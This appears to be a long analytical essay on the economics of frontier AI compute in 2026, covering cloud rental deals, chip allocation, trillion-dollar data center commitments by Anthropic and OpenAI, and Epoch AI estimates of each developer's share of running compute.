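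SpaceX had good reasons to accept a competitor's money. Its AI division was losing about $2.5 billion a quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. In the third quarter, one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid about $5 billion, or 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX can use that income to expand Colossus 2, where it was training its next model, Grok 5. SpaceX also planned to rent capacity to other companies, according to Verdict.

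In the AI 2027 scenario, the White House considers seizing the trailing companies' data centers for OpenBrain. SpaceX voluntarily handed over a large data center to Anthropic, because Anthropic would pay more for the chips than SpaceX was earning from them in its own AI business. A leader with more revenue can therefore gain a rival's compute without government help, and faster than it could build its own.

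But Anthropic may not keep that compute for long. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote about the original contract that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". Under the October terms, SpaceX could take back all the capacity by the end of May 2027. It would have a reason to do so if Grok improved enough for SpaceX to earn more by running it on the chips than Anthropic pays for them.

### When a cloud company prefers competition

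Cloud companies usually gain when several developers compete for their capacity. Suppose developer A can earn $4 billion a year from a data center and developer B can earn $3.5 billion, while ordinary cloud customers would pay $2.5 billion. A has to offer at least $3.5 billion to outbid B. If B goes out of business, A can rent it for just over $2.5 billion, and the cloud company earns about $1 billion a year less.

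Owning part of A offsets little of this loss. With a 15% stake, the cloud company recovers $0.15 billion of the $1 billion that A saves on rent. It would gain from B's disappearance only if the lack of competition also raised A's profit from customers by more than $5.7 billion a year. For a cloud company with ten such buildings, the threshold would be $57 billion. A single dominant developer could threaten to build its own data centers, which gives its suppliers another reason to keep its rivals in business.

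A cloud company has more reason to favor one developer when it needs a customer for its own chips. Amazon designs the Trainium chip, and Anthropic is by far its largest outside customer. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent in computing power to 470,000 Nvidia H100s, with Anthropic as the main or only user. Because Anthropic has adapted its software to Trainium, it would be hard for Anthropic to switch to other chips and for Amazon to find a replacement customer.

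A cloud company with its own frontier model has to weigh the rent against the help it gives a competitor. It should refuse capacity if

profit from own use + *p* × harm from a stronger rival > profit from rent

where *p* is the chance that the rival can't get the capacity elsewhere. Suppose Google could earn $1 billion a year by renting out a data center and $0.8 billion by using it for Gemini, and a stronger rival would cost Gemini $0.5 billion. Google should rent it out if *p* is 0.2, since refusing is then worth $0.9 billion, but not if *p* is 0.6.

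The move to many suppliers lowered *p*, which made refusals less useful. A shortage raises *p* again, but it also raises the rent, as SpaceX's price shows. Long contracts also limit what a supplier can refuse. Even so, Anthropic warns that cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, including "competitors in which they have invested". This risk is greatest for new capacity that no contract covers yet.

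### How Nvidia divides scarce chips

Nvidia has less direct control over which developer leads, because cloud companies buy most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7% or 8%. When Nvidia chooses whom to supply, it therefore first determines which of these companies can expand.

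How a chip company rations its chips could still change the spending gap between the leader and its closest rival. Suppose the company can make 8 million chips but has orders for 10 million, including 4 million for data centers the leader will use and 2 million for data centers the rival will use.

| How Nvidia divides 8 million chips | For the leader | For the rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 80% of their order | 3.2 million | 1.6 million | 2.0 |
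| No developer gets more than 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.0 million | 1.25 |
| The leader's order comes first | 4.0 million | 1.3 million | 3.0 |

Nvidia has commercial reasons to spread its chips among different customers. The largest cloud companies pay less per chip than other customers, and Google and Amazon also design competing chips. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's growth came mainly from customers outside the top five, and the top five's share of data center revenue slipped to just over half. But Nvidia doesn't publish its allocation decisions, so these figures may only reflect who ordered the most. Nvidia's investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic also fit a strategy of keeping several big customers.

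A shortage of Nvidia chips would hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic. OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia, while Amazon's Trainium chips may have made up about half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, and Google's TPUs provided some of the rest. Even if Nvidia cut every customer's order by the same percentage, Anthropic could gain computing power relative to OpenAI.

### Rivals that can pay for themselves

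Google spent about $90 billion on capex in 2025 and Meta spent $72 billion. OpenAI paid about $16 billion for cloud compute that year and Anthropic about $7 billion. The comparison overstates Google's and Meta's advantage, since capex buys equipment that lasts for years and much of it supports advertising or, in Google's case, cloud customers. But both could fund frontier research from already profitable businesses, without persuading investors that the research would pay for itself.

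This gives them more room to cut prices. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026, so an 11% price cut would have wiped out that profit if customers had bought the same amount. Google could match that cut on Gemini and cover the loss with advertising profits. If a leader that depends on outside capital lost its profit this way, investors might provide less money for its next data centers.

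Google has a strong reason not to start such a price war because it owns so much of Anthropic. If lower prices caused the 70% to 81% fall in Anthropic's value that PitchBook calculated, Google's stake would be worth $103 billion to $119 billion less than at the IPO price. The price war might also endanger the rent that Anthropic has promised to pay through 2033. Google therefore benefits if either Gemini or Anthropic wins, though more if Gemini does. Meta has less to lose from lower prices because it has neither a large stake in Anthropic nor a cloud business that rents to it.

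The hyperscalers leading the buildout also have a limited ability to fund themselves. By May 2026, capital spending was taking most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI. Google could probably outlast a developer that investors had stopped funding, but it could hardly double its spending again from profits alone. Its plan to raise $80 billion for AI makes it more dependent on the capital markets that developers also rely on.

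## What a trillion dollars of data centers means

Google needs outside money for AI partly because it has already promised to buy so much. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the end of September 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had committed $924 billion to future purchases and $152 billion to other obligations, including leases that hadn't begun. These commitments total over a trillion dollars, but they have little to do with the trillion-dollar training cluster (a group of chips that work together to train one model) in some AGI scenarios. People use the trillion-dollar figure for at least four different things.

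| What adds up to a trillion dollars | Example | Period |
|---|---|---|
| One training cluster | Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2030 | a few years of construction |
| One company's commitments | Alphabet, $1.08 trillion; Anthropic, $901 billion | Anthropic's run to 2045 |
| The industry's capex in a year | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, probably in 2027 | one year |
| A cumulative total | all the capex of those four companies so far, over $2 trillion | their whole history |

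These totals overlap. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121 billion, and Google has to order chips and buildings to provide that capacity, so both companies report commitments for the same capacity. Google's part appears again as capex when the equipment arrives. *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, put the commitments of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $3 trillion. Adding Anthropic's commitments to that figure would count many of the same chips twice.

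### Aschenbrenner's forecast of 2024

The trillion-dollar cluster comes from *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner started with the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022. The compute behind the largest models had been growing about threefold a year, and he extended that trend to 2030. The last column is his separate estimate of what the whole world would invest in AI that year.

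| Year | Largest cluster, H100e | Cost | Power | World AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion |

The costs are for building a cluster, not renting one for a single training run. Aschenbrenner argued that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and that a developer also needs compute for experiments and failed runs. He assumed that a dollar would buy about 35% more compute each year and that each H100e would need one kilowatt, including cooling and networking.

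He called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He thought a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, would probably be enough for AGI. The trillion-dollar cluster was for superintelligence, or for AGI if it proved harder than he expected.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a much smaller figure for the same year. The cost of the leading machine had doubled roughly every year. If that trend continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW of power, which is still more than any existing industrial site uses.

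### The argument that the money would be found

Aschenbrenner expected companies to keep investing as long as each round of spending paid off. OpenAI's revenue run rate had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. If sales kept doubling at that pace, he thought, a company like Google or Microsoft could reach $100 billion a year from AI around the middle of 2026. For example, Microsoft would bring in $140 billion a year if a third of its roughly 350 million paid Office subscribers spent another $100 a month on AI. With sales like that, he expected the largest technology companies to invest hundreds of billions of dollars each, partly with borrowed money.

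Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was about half a year early. Doubling every six months from $2 billion in February 2024 gives a run rate of $100 billion in December 2026, when Reuters' sources expect Anthropic to reach it. But he had in mind companies that already earned $100 billion to $300 billion a year from other products, and Anthropic has no other business to fall back on.

His second argument was that societies had paid for buildouts of this size before. A trillion dollars a year is about 3% of US output. British investors put about 40% of a year's national output into railways between 1841 and 1850, equivalent to about $11 trillion in the United States today. Telecom companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's money on internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001, and governments have borrowed more than a year's national output to fight wars.

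These precedents are much better evidence that an industry could spend a trillion dollars a year than that a trillion dollars could go into one cluster. Many companies built the railways and the telecom networks, and wartime governments can tax. On Aschenbrenner's list, the nearest precedents for a single project are the Manhattan and Apollo programs, which each cost about 0.4% of US output at their peaks, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. A company that built a trillion-dollar cluster over three years would have to spend more than three times as much each year.

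### What the industry spends in a year

These are the latest figures Fitzgerald collected from the four largest spenders. Microsoft's third-quarter figure is the total minus the other three companies' figures.

| | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | $170 billion |
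| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

The 2027 guidance that Fitzgerald quotes contains no figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely in 2027, which would be only about 19% above the third quarter's pace of about $840 billion a year.

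Aschenbrenner's forecast for the industry was therefore too low. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, and these four companies alone will spend over 40% more than that. Some of their capex is not for AI (about a third of Amazon's in the third quarter went to businesses other than its cloud), but other companies are investing in AI too.

His forecast for single clusters looks less accurate. One-gigawatt sites arrived roughly on schedule, but a 10 GW cluster in 2028 now seems unlikely. One of the largest planned sites is in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has reserved up to about 8 GW. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that only the first 800 MW should be running by 2028.

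So far the money has gone into many sites owned by several companies. Even Amazon, the biggest spender, expects to spend only about 10% more than Google in 2026.

### What a gigawatt costs and contains

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion for each gigawatt that its servers use. Of this, $30 billion pays for servers and other computing hardware and $14 billion for land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. Cooling and other overheads also use power, so the cost for each gigawatt that the whole site can draw is lower, closer to $30 billion. About $20 billion of that is hardware if the proportions stay the same.

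Dean expected an H100e to cost about $20,000 in 2026, including servers and networking, so $20 billion buys about a million. An estimate based on power gives almost the same answer. A current Nvidia Blackwell chip needs a little over 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, and counts as about 2.5 H100e, so a gigawatt supports roughly 1.1 million H100e.

| | One gigawatt | $100 billion site | $1 trillion site |
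|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $30 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Computing hardware | $20 billion | $68 billion | $680 billion |
| Power | 1 GW | 3.3 GW | 33 GW |
| Compute | 1 million H100e | 3.3 million H100e | 33 million H100e |
| American homes that use as much power | 750,000 | 2.5 million | 25 million |

Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater data center to cost more than $100 billion when it is complete. A $1 trillion site would hold about 1.7 times as much compute as the world had at the end of 2025 and use about 7% of US electricity. Google expects its servers to last six years. At that rate, the hardware in a trillion-dollar site would lose about $113 billion in value a year, more than any AI developer's run-rate revenue in the autumn of 2026.

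Aschenbrenner's version has three times as much compute and power for about the same money. His compute figure could still turn out right, because four years of 35% annual improvement in compute per dollar would raise what a trillion dollars buys from 33 million H100e to about 110 million. His power figure is probably too high for that budget. If chips improve as quickly per watt as they do per dollar, a trillion dollars will still buy about 33 GW in 2030, and a 100 GW cluster would cost about $3 trillion.

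A company could also spend a trillion dollars renting computing power. On Dean's figures, using one H100e for a year costs about $10,000, so a gigawatt costs about $10 billion a year. A trillion dollars would therefore rent 20 GW for five years. That price includes electricity and the owner's profit, but the company would own nothing at the end.

### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Most of what Anthropic has promised to pay is rent of this kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the dates from the company's November filing.

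| When Anthropic expects the cost | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The commitments up to the end of 2030 total $451.6 billion, or about $106 billion a year, which is about 1.3 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue in October. Nearly half of the headline figure falls after 2030, when the annual average is much lower. Anthropic will no doubt sign more contracts before then.

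The total also grew quickly. *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) cited a count of $517 billion in early September. In late October, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put the total at up to $750 billion, including chip leases. Some of this growth comes from new contracts and some from counting more kinds of obligation.

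Some of Anthropic's contracts are more binding than others. AIStockWire lists $671.5 billion of them, and marks $441.7 billion as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Kahn's total for four large suppliers implies that about $114 billion is for SpaceX, under contracts that Anthropic can end at short notice.

### OpenAI's five totals

Within a year, reported figures for OpenAI's plans have ranged from $600 billion to $1.4 trillion. The figures below are listed by date and come from Goldman (2025), *Meet the power broker of the AI age*; Ghaffary (2026), *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*; Hess (2026), *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*; Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*; and AIStockWire.

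| Reported in | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about $1.4 trillion | deals for about 30 GW of capacity, over about eight years |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | planned compute spending by 2030 |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | planned compute spending by 2030, revised |
| September 2026 | $856 billion | compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 |
| November 2026 | $730 billion | signed contracts at full value, some of which run past 2030 |

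OpenAI presented the change from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion as a more moderate plan, but the two totals cover different periods. Altman said in November 2025 that the $1.4 trillion covered about eight years, or until around 2033. At an even pace, about $900 billion of that would have come before the end of 2030, so the cut for those years was closer to a third than to a half. The $856 billion figure comes from a July presentation that the Financial Times obtained. Stan notes that "infrastructure" may include things that the $600 billion figure from February left out, so the plan may have grown by less than the 43% difference between the two figures.

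In the same presentation, OpenAI projected that revenue would grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and that it would use up $278 billion of cash over those five years. These figures are consistent with each other. Revenue growing steadily by 77% a year would total about $760 billion. Adding the $278 billion would let OpenAI spend a little over $1 trillion, enough for $856 billion of compute and about $180 billion for everything else. It is unclear whether revenue can grow that fast after a flat autumn.

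The two developers' totals cover different periods, so comparing them directly can mislead. Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) puts Anthropic ahead by setting its $895 billion through 2045 (the total in a slightly earlier filing) against OpenAI's $750 billion through 2030. Up to 2030, OpenAI plans to spend 1.7 to 1.9 times what Anthropic has contracted for, though a plan is easier to change than a contract. AIStockWire's totals for signed contracts are the closest to a fair comparison, and they put OpenAI only 9% ahead.

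### Limits that a single buyer runs into

A developer with the money for a trillion-dollar site would still struggle to get enough chips to fill it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that supply could meet only about 70% of demand, as reported by 鲍 and 张 in *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were already the tightest parts of chip production in 2024. Aschenbrenner attributed this to both being specialized for AI. Chipmakers can move wafers from phones to AI chips, but they had little older packaging and memory capacity to convert.

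These shortages limit the industry's total output more than they limit any one buyer's share, because a rich developer can outbid others for chips, up to a point. Dean expected the world to produce 60 million H100e in 2027, so a single trillion-dollar site would need more than half of a year's production.

Power is harder to get quickly, even though it is a small part of the cost. Aschenbrenner estimated that a gas power plant costs about $1 billion per gigawatt, roughly 3% of the data center's cost. If $20 billion of hardware with a six-year life sits idle for a year for lack of electricity, it loses over $3 billion of value, more than three times the price of the plant. So a developer should be willing to pay far more than the normal price for a turbine that arrives a year sooner.

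High bids can move a buyer up the queue, but they don't make factories deliver faster. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that waits for the largest gas turbines have reached six years and that manufacturers have sold their production through 2027. Aschenbrenner was right in 2024 that power would be the main constraint, but he was too optimistic that large gas plants could be built in about two years.

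A grid connection is even less flexible because it belongs to a particular site, so a developer can't buy a spare one and use it elsewhere. Some companies generate their own power instead. Anthropic plans gas-powered data centers and will pay for their fuel, according to EconoTimes.

Unfinished buildings also delay new computing capacity. Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. OpenAI has contracts with Oracle for 6 GW, most of which was still under development in September. Broadcom, which is making OpenAI's first custom chip, said land, power and finished buildings would determine when the chips could start running.

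Spreading compute over many sites avoids some of these problems, since ten 1 GW connections are easier to find than one 10 GW connection. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* expects developers to split training runs between sites for this reason. If splitting works well, nobody needs a trillion-dollar cluster in one place, and a developer's total compute matters more than the size of its largest site.

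A developer that raises more money than its rivals therefore needs years to turn it into more compute. If it raises $100 billion today, it mostly gets capacity that its suppliers began planning some time ago, unless it can take over a site that another company has already built, as Anthropic did with SpaceX's.

### What take-or-pay contracts do to a lead

When capacity is this scarce, a long contract is valuable because it reserves future supply. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion in signed contracts that AIStockWire tracks. The next largest buyers, Microsoft and Meta, have contracts worth about $71 billion and $65 billion, but these figures understate their capacity because hyperscalers build most of their own. A smaller developer that wants several gigawatts in 2028 has to compete for what is left. The contracts do little to give OpenAI or Anthropic a lead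 over the other, because both have reserved similar amounts.

The danger is that the payments stay the same even if revenue falls short. Anthropic wrote in its filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." To estimate roughly how large a shortfall it could absorb, suppose it starts with the $250 billion of cash it had after its listing, spends $25 billion a year on everything except compute, signs no new contracts and raises no more money.

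| Annual revenue from October 2026 | Total revenue to the end of 2030 | Cash left at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $81 billion | $344 billion | $36 billion |
| Falls by a quarter | $258 billion | −$50 billion |
| Falls by half | $172 billion | −$136 billion |

Anthropic could just about survive four years without revenue growth, which is better than the headline figure of $900.9 billion suggests. If revenue fell by 25% and stayed there, the company would run short of money. Ending the SpaceX contracts early could save about $90 billion, enough to close the gap in the second row but not in the third. But Anthropic would lose the compute, which SpaceX could then rent to a rival.

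Amodei described this choice in December 2025. If Anthropic reserves too little, customers go to competitors, and if it reserves too much, it may not be able to pay. He said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to grow faster about nine times out of ten. Kahn reports that Anthropic also offers business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which shifts some of the risk to them. But at the end of September, customers' contracts covered only about a fifth of what Anthropic owed for the next twelve months.

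In a slump, the contracts could put the leading company at a disadvantage. If rents fell by 40%, a rival without long contracts could get for $42 billion what Anthropic had agreed to buy for $70.7 billion. OpenAI would be in similar or worse trouble, since it has promised to spend as much with less revenue and less cash. Google and Meta would be best placed to benefit, since they have other profits and could use their own idle data centers to train models.

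## How much of the world's AI computing power the leader has

Much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay for doesn't exist yet. Neither company publishes a count of its chips, so it's hard to know how much compute each can run today. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which infers the number of chips from electrical power, spending and known data centers. It estimates that OpenAI had about 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest American developers together probably had less than half.

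### From megawatts to chips

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time, though in units of power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

The 1,900 MW could be the power of the computing equipment alone or of whole sites, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it is the equipment alone. If it covers whole sites, the equipment would draw about 1,100 to 1,700 MW, and OpenAI might have had only a little over a million H100e.

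The next step is to work out which chips used the power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so it keeps old chips while it adds new ones. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales a few months earlier. That gives about 1.5 Hopper-generation chips (such as the H100) for every newer Blackwell chip by the end of 2025.

Dividing the power by the watts that each chip needs, including its share of the server and networking, then gives the number of chips. A simplified version with two kinds of chip looks like this:

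| | Power per chip | Chips | Total power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,453 W | 663,000 | 963 MW | 0.66 million H100e |
| Blackwell | 2,090 W | 448,000 | 936 MW | 1.13 million H100e |
| Total | – | 1.11 million | 1,900 MW | 1.80 million H100e |

A Blackwell chip draws about 1.4 times as much power as a Hopper chip but counts as 2.53 H100e, so the total depends on the mix of chips. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes older A100 chips, gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

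The interval comes from a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result. The middle 90% of the results form the interval. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that the input ranges involve some guesswork, so the true uncertainty could be wider.

Spending offers a separate check:

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

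OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because spending was rising, the annual rate at the end of December 2025 was higher than the year's total, at about $24 billion if growth was smooth. Epoch AI's central estimate from this method is 1.64 million H100e (1.14 to 2.41 million), or about $1.70 per H100e per hour at that rate.

The two central estimates for the end of 2025 are only 6% apart, which is reassuring because one relies on OpenAI's own power figures and the other on press reports of its spending. They differ more for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 H100e and the spending method 506,000. OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is therefore better established than its growth during the year, which was 4.5-fold by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method.

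### A rival's figure for Anthropic

The main figure for Anthropic's computing power comes from OpenAI, which estimated in an April 2026 memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 (Key Context, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Quartz (2026) reported that both companies were preparing to list their shares and that OpenAI was arguing its infrastructure gave it a structural lead. OpenAI therefore had an obvious reason to understate Anthropic's computing power. Epoch AI uses the estimate but gives a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

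Anthropic's mix of chips is different too. Amazon's Trainium2 probably accounted for about half of its power, and a megawatt of Trainium2 supplies only about 754 H100e, compared with 977 for a typical mix of Nvidia and Google chips. The blended figure is 865:

1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising the share of Trainium2 from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

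Anthropic's spending suggests a lower number, but one that is implausibly low. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42% of what OpenAI spent, while the memo puts its power at 74% of OpenAI's. With 42% of OpenAI's compute, Anthropic would have about 730,000 H100e. But Amazon's campus in Indiana alone had about 470,000, and another Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, had about 200,000. That would leave only 60,000 H100e for all the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic rents elsewhere.

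So the power figure looks more accurate. Anthropic probably spent less because it added much of its capacity late in the year and Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's.

### Dividing up Google's and Meta's chips

Outsiders have a fairly good idea of how many chips Google and Meta own, but not of how many their frontier AI divisions get to use. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI estimates that 3.42 million were running. Google DeepMind needs some of the half that goes to Google's cloud business, because that business also sells Gemini to companies. It uses a larger part of the other half, for research and for consumer products:

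3.42 million × (½ × 35% + ½ × 57%) ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 35% and 57% are informed guesses. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported almost $17 billion in 2025 under an accounting item that consists mainly of shared AI research. That is about 90% of what OpenAI spent on research and development. Google also gets more compute per dollar, partly because it doesn't pay a cloud company's markup. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that 40% of Google's compute went to DeepMind's training. These figures make a very small share unlikely, but the interval still runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million.

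Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, split between Meta Superintelligence Labs, its frontier AI division, and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. In early 2025 the company expected most of that year's capex to support its core business, but it then hired heavily for the AI division and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI therefore estimates the division's share at anywhere from 33% to 80%, and adds about 90,000 H100e that Meta may have been renting from other companies.

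The computing power of SpaceX's AI division is the easiest of the five to estimate, because nearly all its chips were in two data centers, Colossus 1 and 2, and SpaceX has published details of both.

| Compute used, H100e | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
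| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

In its methodology, Epoch AI estimates 635,000 H100e for SpaceX in 2025, with a one-in-three chance that some additional chips at Colossus 2 were already running. "Used" here means available to the developer, so the estimates include chips that were idle part of the time.

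On the central estimates, OpenAI had 1.1 times as much compute as DeepMind and 1.5 times as much as Anthropic. The difference between OpenAI and DeepMind is well within the margin of error. The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic also overlap, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic, partly because it raised about 50% more money in 2025.

Overlapping intervals can also exaggerate the doubt about which of two companies is ahead. In its notes on chip ownership, Epoch AI warns that estimates for different companies can share errors. For example, if Nvidia's servers draw more power than Epoch AI assumes, the estimated totals for OpenAI and Anthropic would both fall.

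### Chips sold and chips running

Calculating a share from any of these numbers also requires the world total. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but not all were running. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its maker books the revenue, which may be when a server assembler receives it. The finished servers must then be delivered to a data center and installed. Installation took CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. Some buyers of Blackwell servers waited much longer in early 2025 because the racks overheated.

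A short delay leaves out a lot of chips when sales are growing fast. If the total stock grows by a factor of *g* each year and chips take *t* years to start running, then

running chips = chips sold × *g*^(−*t*)

The stock roughly tripled in 2025. With *g* = 3, 76% of the chips are running if the delay is one quarter, and 58% if it is two. Epoch AI uses actual sales in earlier quarters and gets about 16 million H100e for a one-quarter delay and 12 million for a two-quarter delay.

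| OpenAI's compute | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million running | Share of 12 million running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million (low) | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 1.74 million (central) | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| 2.19 million (high) | 11% | 14% | 18% |

Epoch AI's range of 10% to 15% matches the shares found by combining the central estimate of OpenAI's compute with each total for running chips, so it reflects uncertainty about the world's compute more than about OpenAI's. The full range is wider, but the 18% figure is unlikely because a longer delay would also mean that OpenAI had received fewer of the new Blackwell chips, which would lower its own compute too.

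Using the same delay for every chip is a simplification. Suppose 20 million H100e have been sold in total, three times as many as a year earlier. If a third of all chips start running as soon as they are sold and the rest wait a year, about 11 million would be running. Assuming that every chip waits a year would give fewer than 7 million.

The delay also affects the total for the five developers. Their central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. If chips take two quarters to install, the 51% is too high, because Google and Meta also have fewer running. The five developers' total then falls to about 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million, which is consistent with the finding that they used less than half.

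Even which company ranks first depends on the share of chips assumed to be running. In Epoch AI's central case, 69% of the chips Google owned were running. If the share was 80%, the same as the worldwide share if 16 million of 20 million chips are running, DeepMind would have had about 1.8 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI.

### Models that run in someone else's data center

When a business buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft runs them on its own chips, which OpenAI's power figures probably don't include. Epoch AI thinks these chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter, to 2.2 million H100e, or 14% to 18% of the compute running worldwide.

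Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their customers, so Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic includes them. The table above therefore counts this cloud-hosted use for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it was.

Epoch AI estimated that cloud-hosted use took up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, on the assumption that it brought in 20% to 25% of revenue. Reuters' later analysis put the cloud companies' part of Anthropic's revenue at about half, so 20% of its compute is probably a better guess. The comparison then looks like this:

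| Compute at the end of 2025, H100e | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Epoch AI counts | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.5 |
| Cloud-hosted use left out for both | 1.74 million | 0.95 million | 1.8 |
| Cloud-hosted use included for both | up to 2.2 million | 1.19 million | up to 1.8 |

Whether to count cloud-hosted chips in a developer's total depends on the question. Counting them helps measure how widely people use the developer's models. They matter less in a race to build the next model, because the developer may not be able to move them to research. The argument for counting them in OpenAI's total weakened in April 2026, when OpenAI stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's revenue from them.

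The five developers' totals also include compute for both research and serving customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, so it had roughly 870,000 H100e for research and development at the end of the year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If the same split applied at the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 800,000 H100e for research and development, nearly as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepMind had about a million H100e for research. So OpenAI led in total compute but may have had little or no lead in compute for developing new models.

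### The chips that Google keeps for other work

Google could shift computing power from its other businesses to DeepMind. If it had kept renting chips to outside customers at the end of 2025 but given DeepMind all the rest, DeepMind would have had about 2.3 million H100e on Epoch AI's central figures, a third more than OpenAI. Google would have lost a great deal by doing this, since the same chips help to choose advertisements and search results. Still, a developer inside a large company could overtake the leader without buying new chips.

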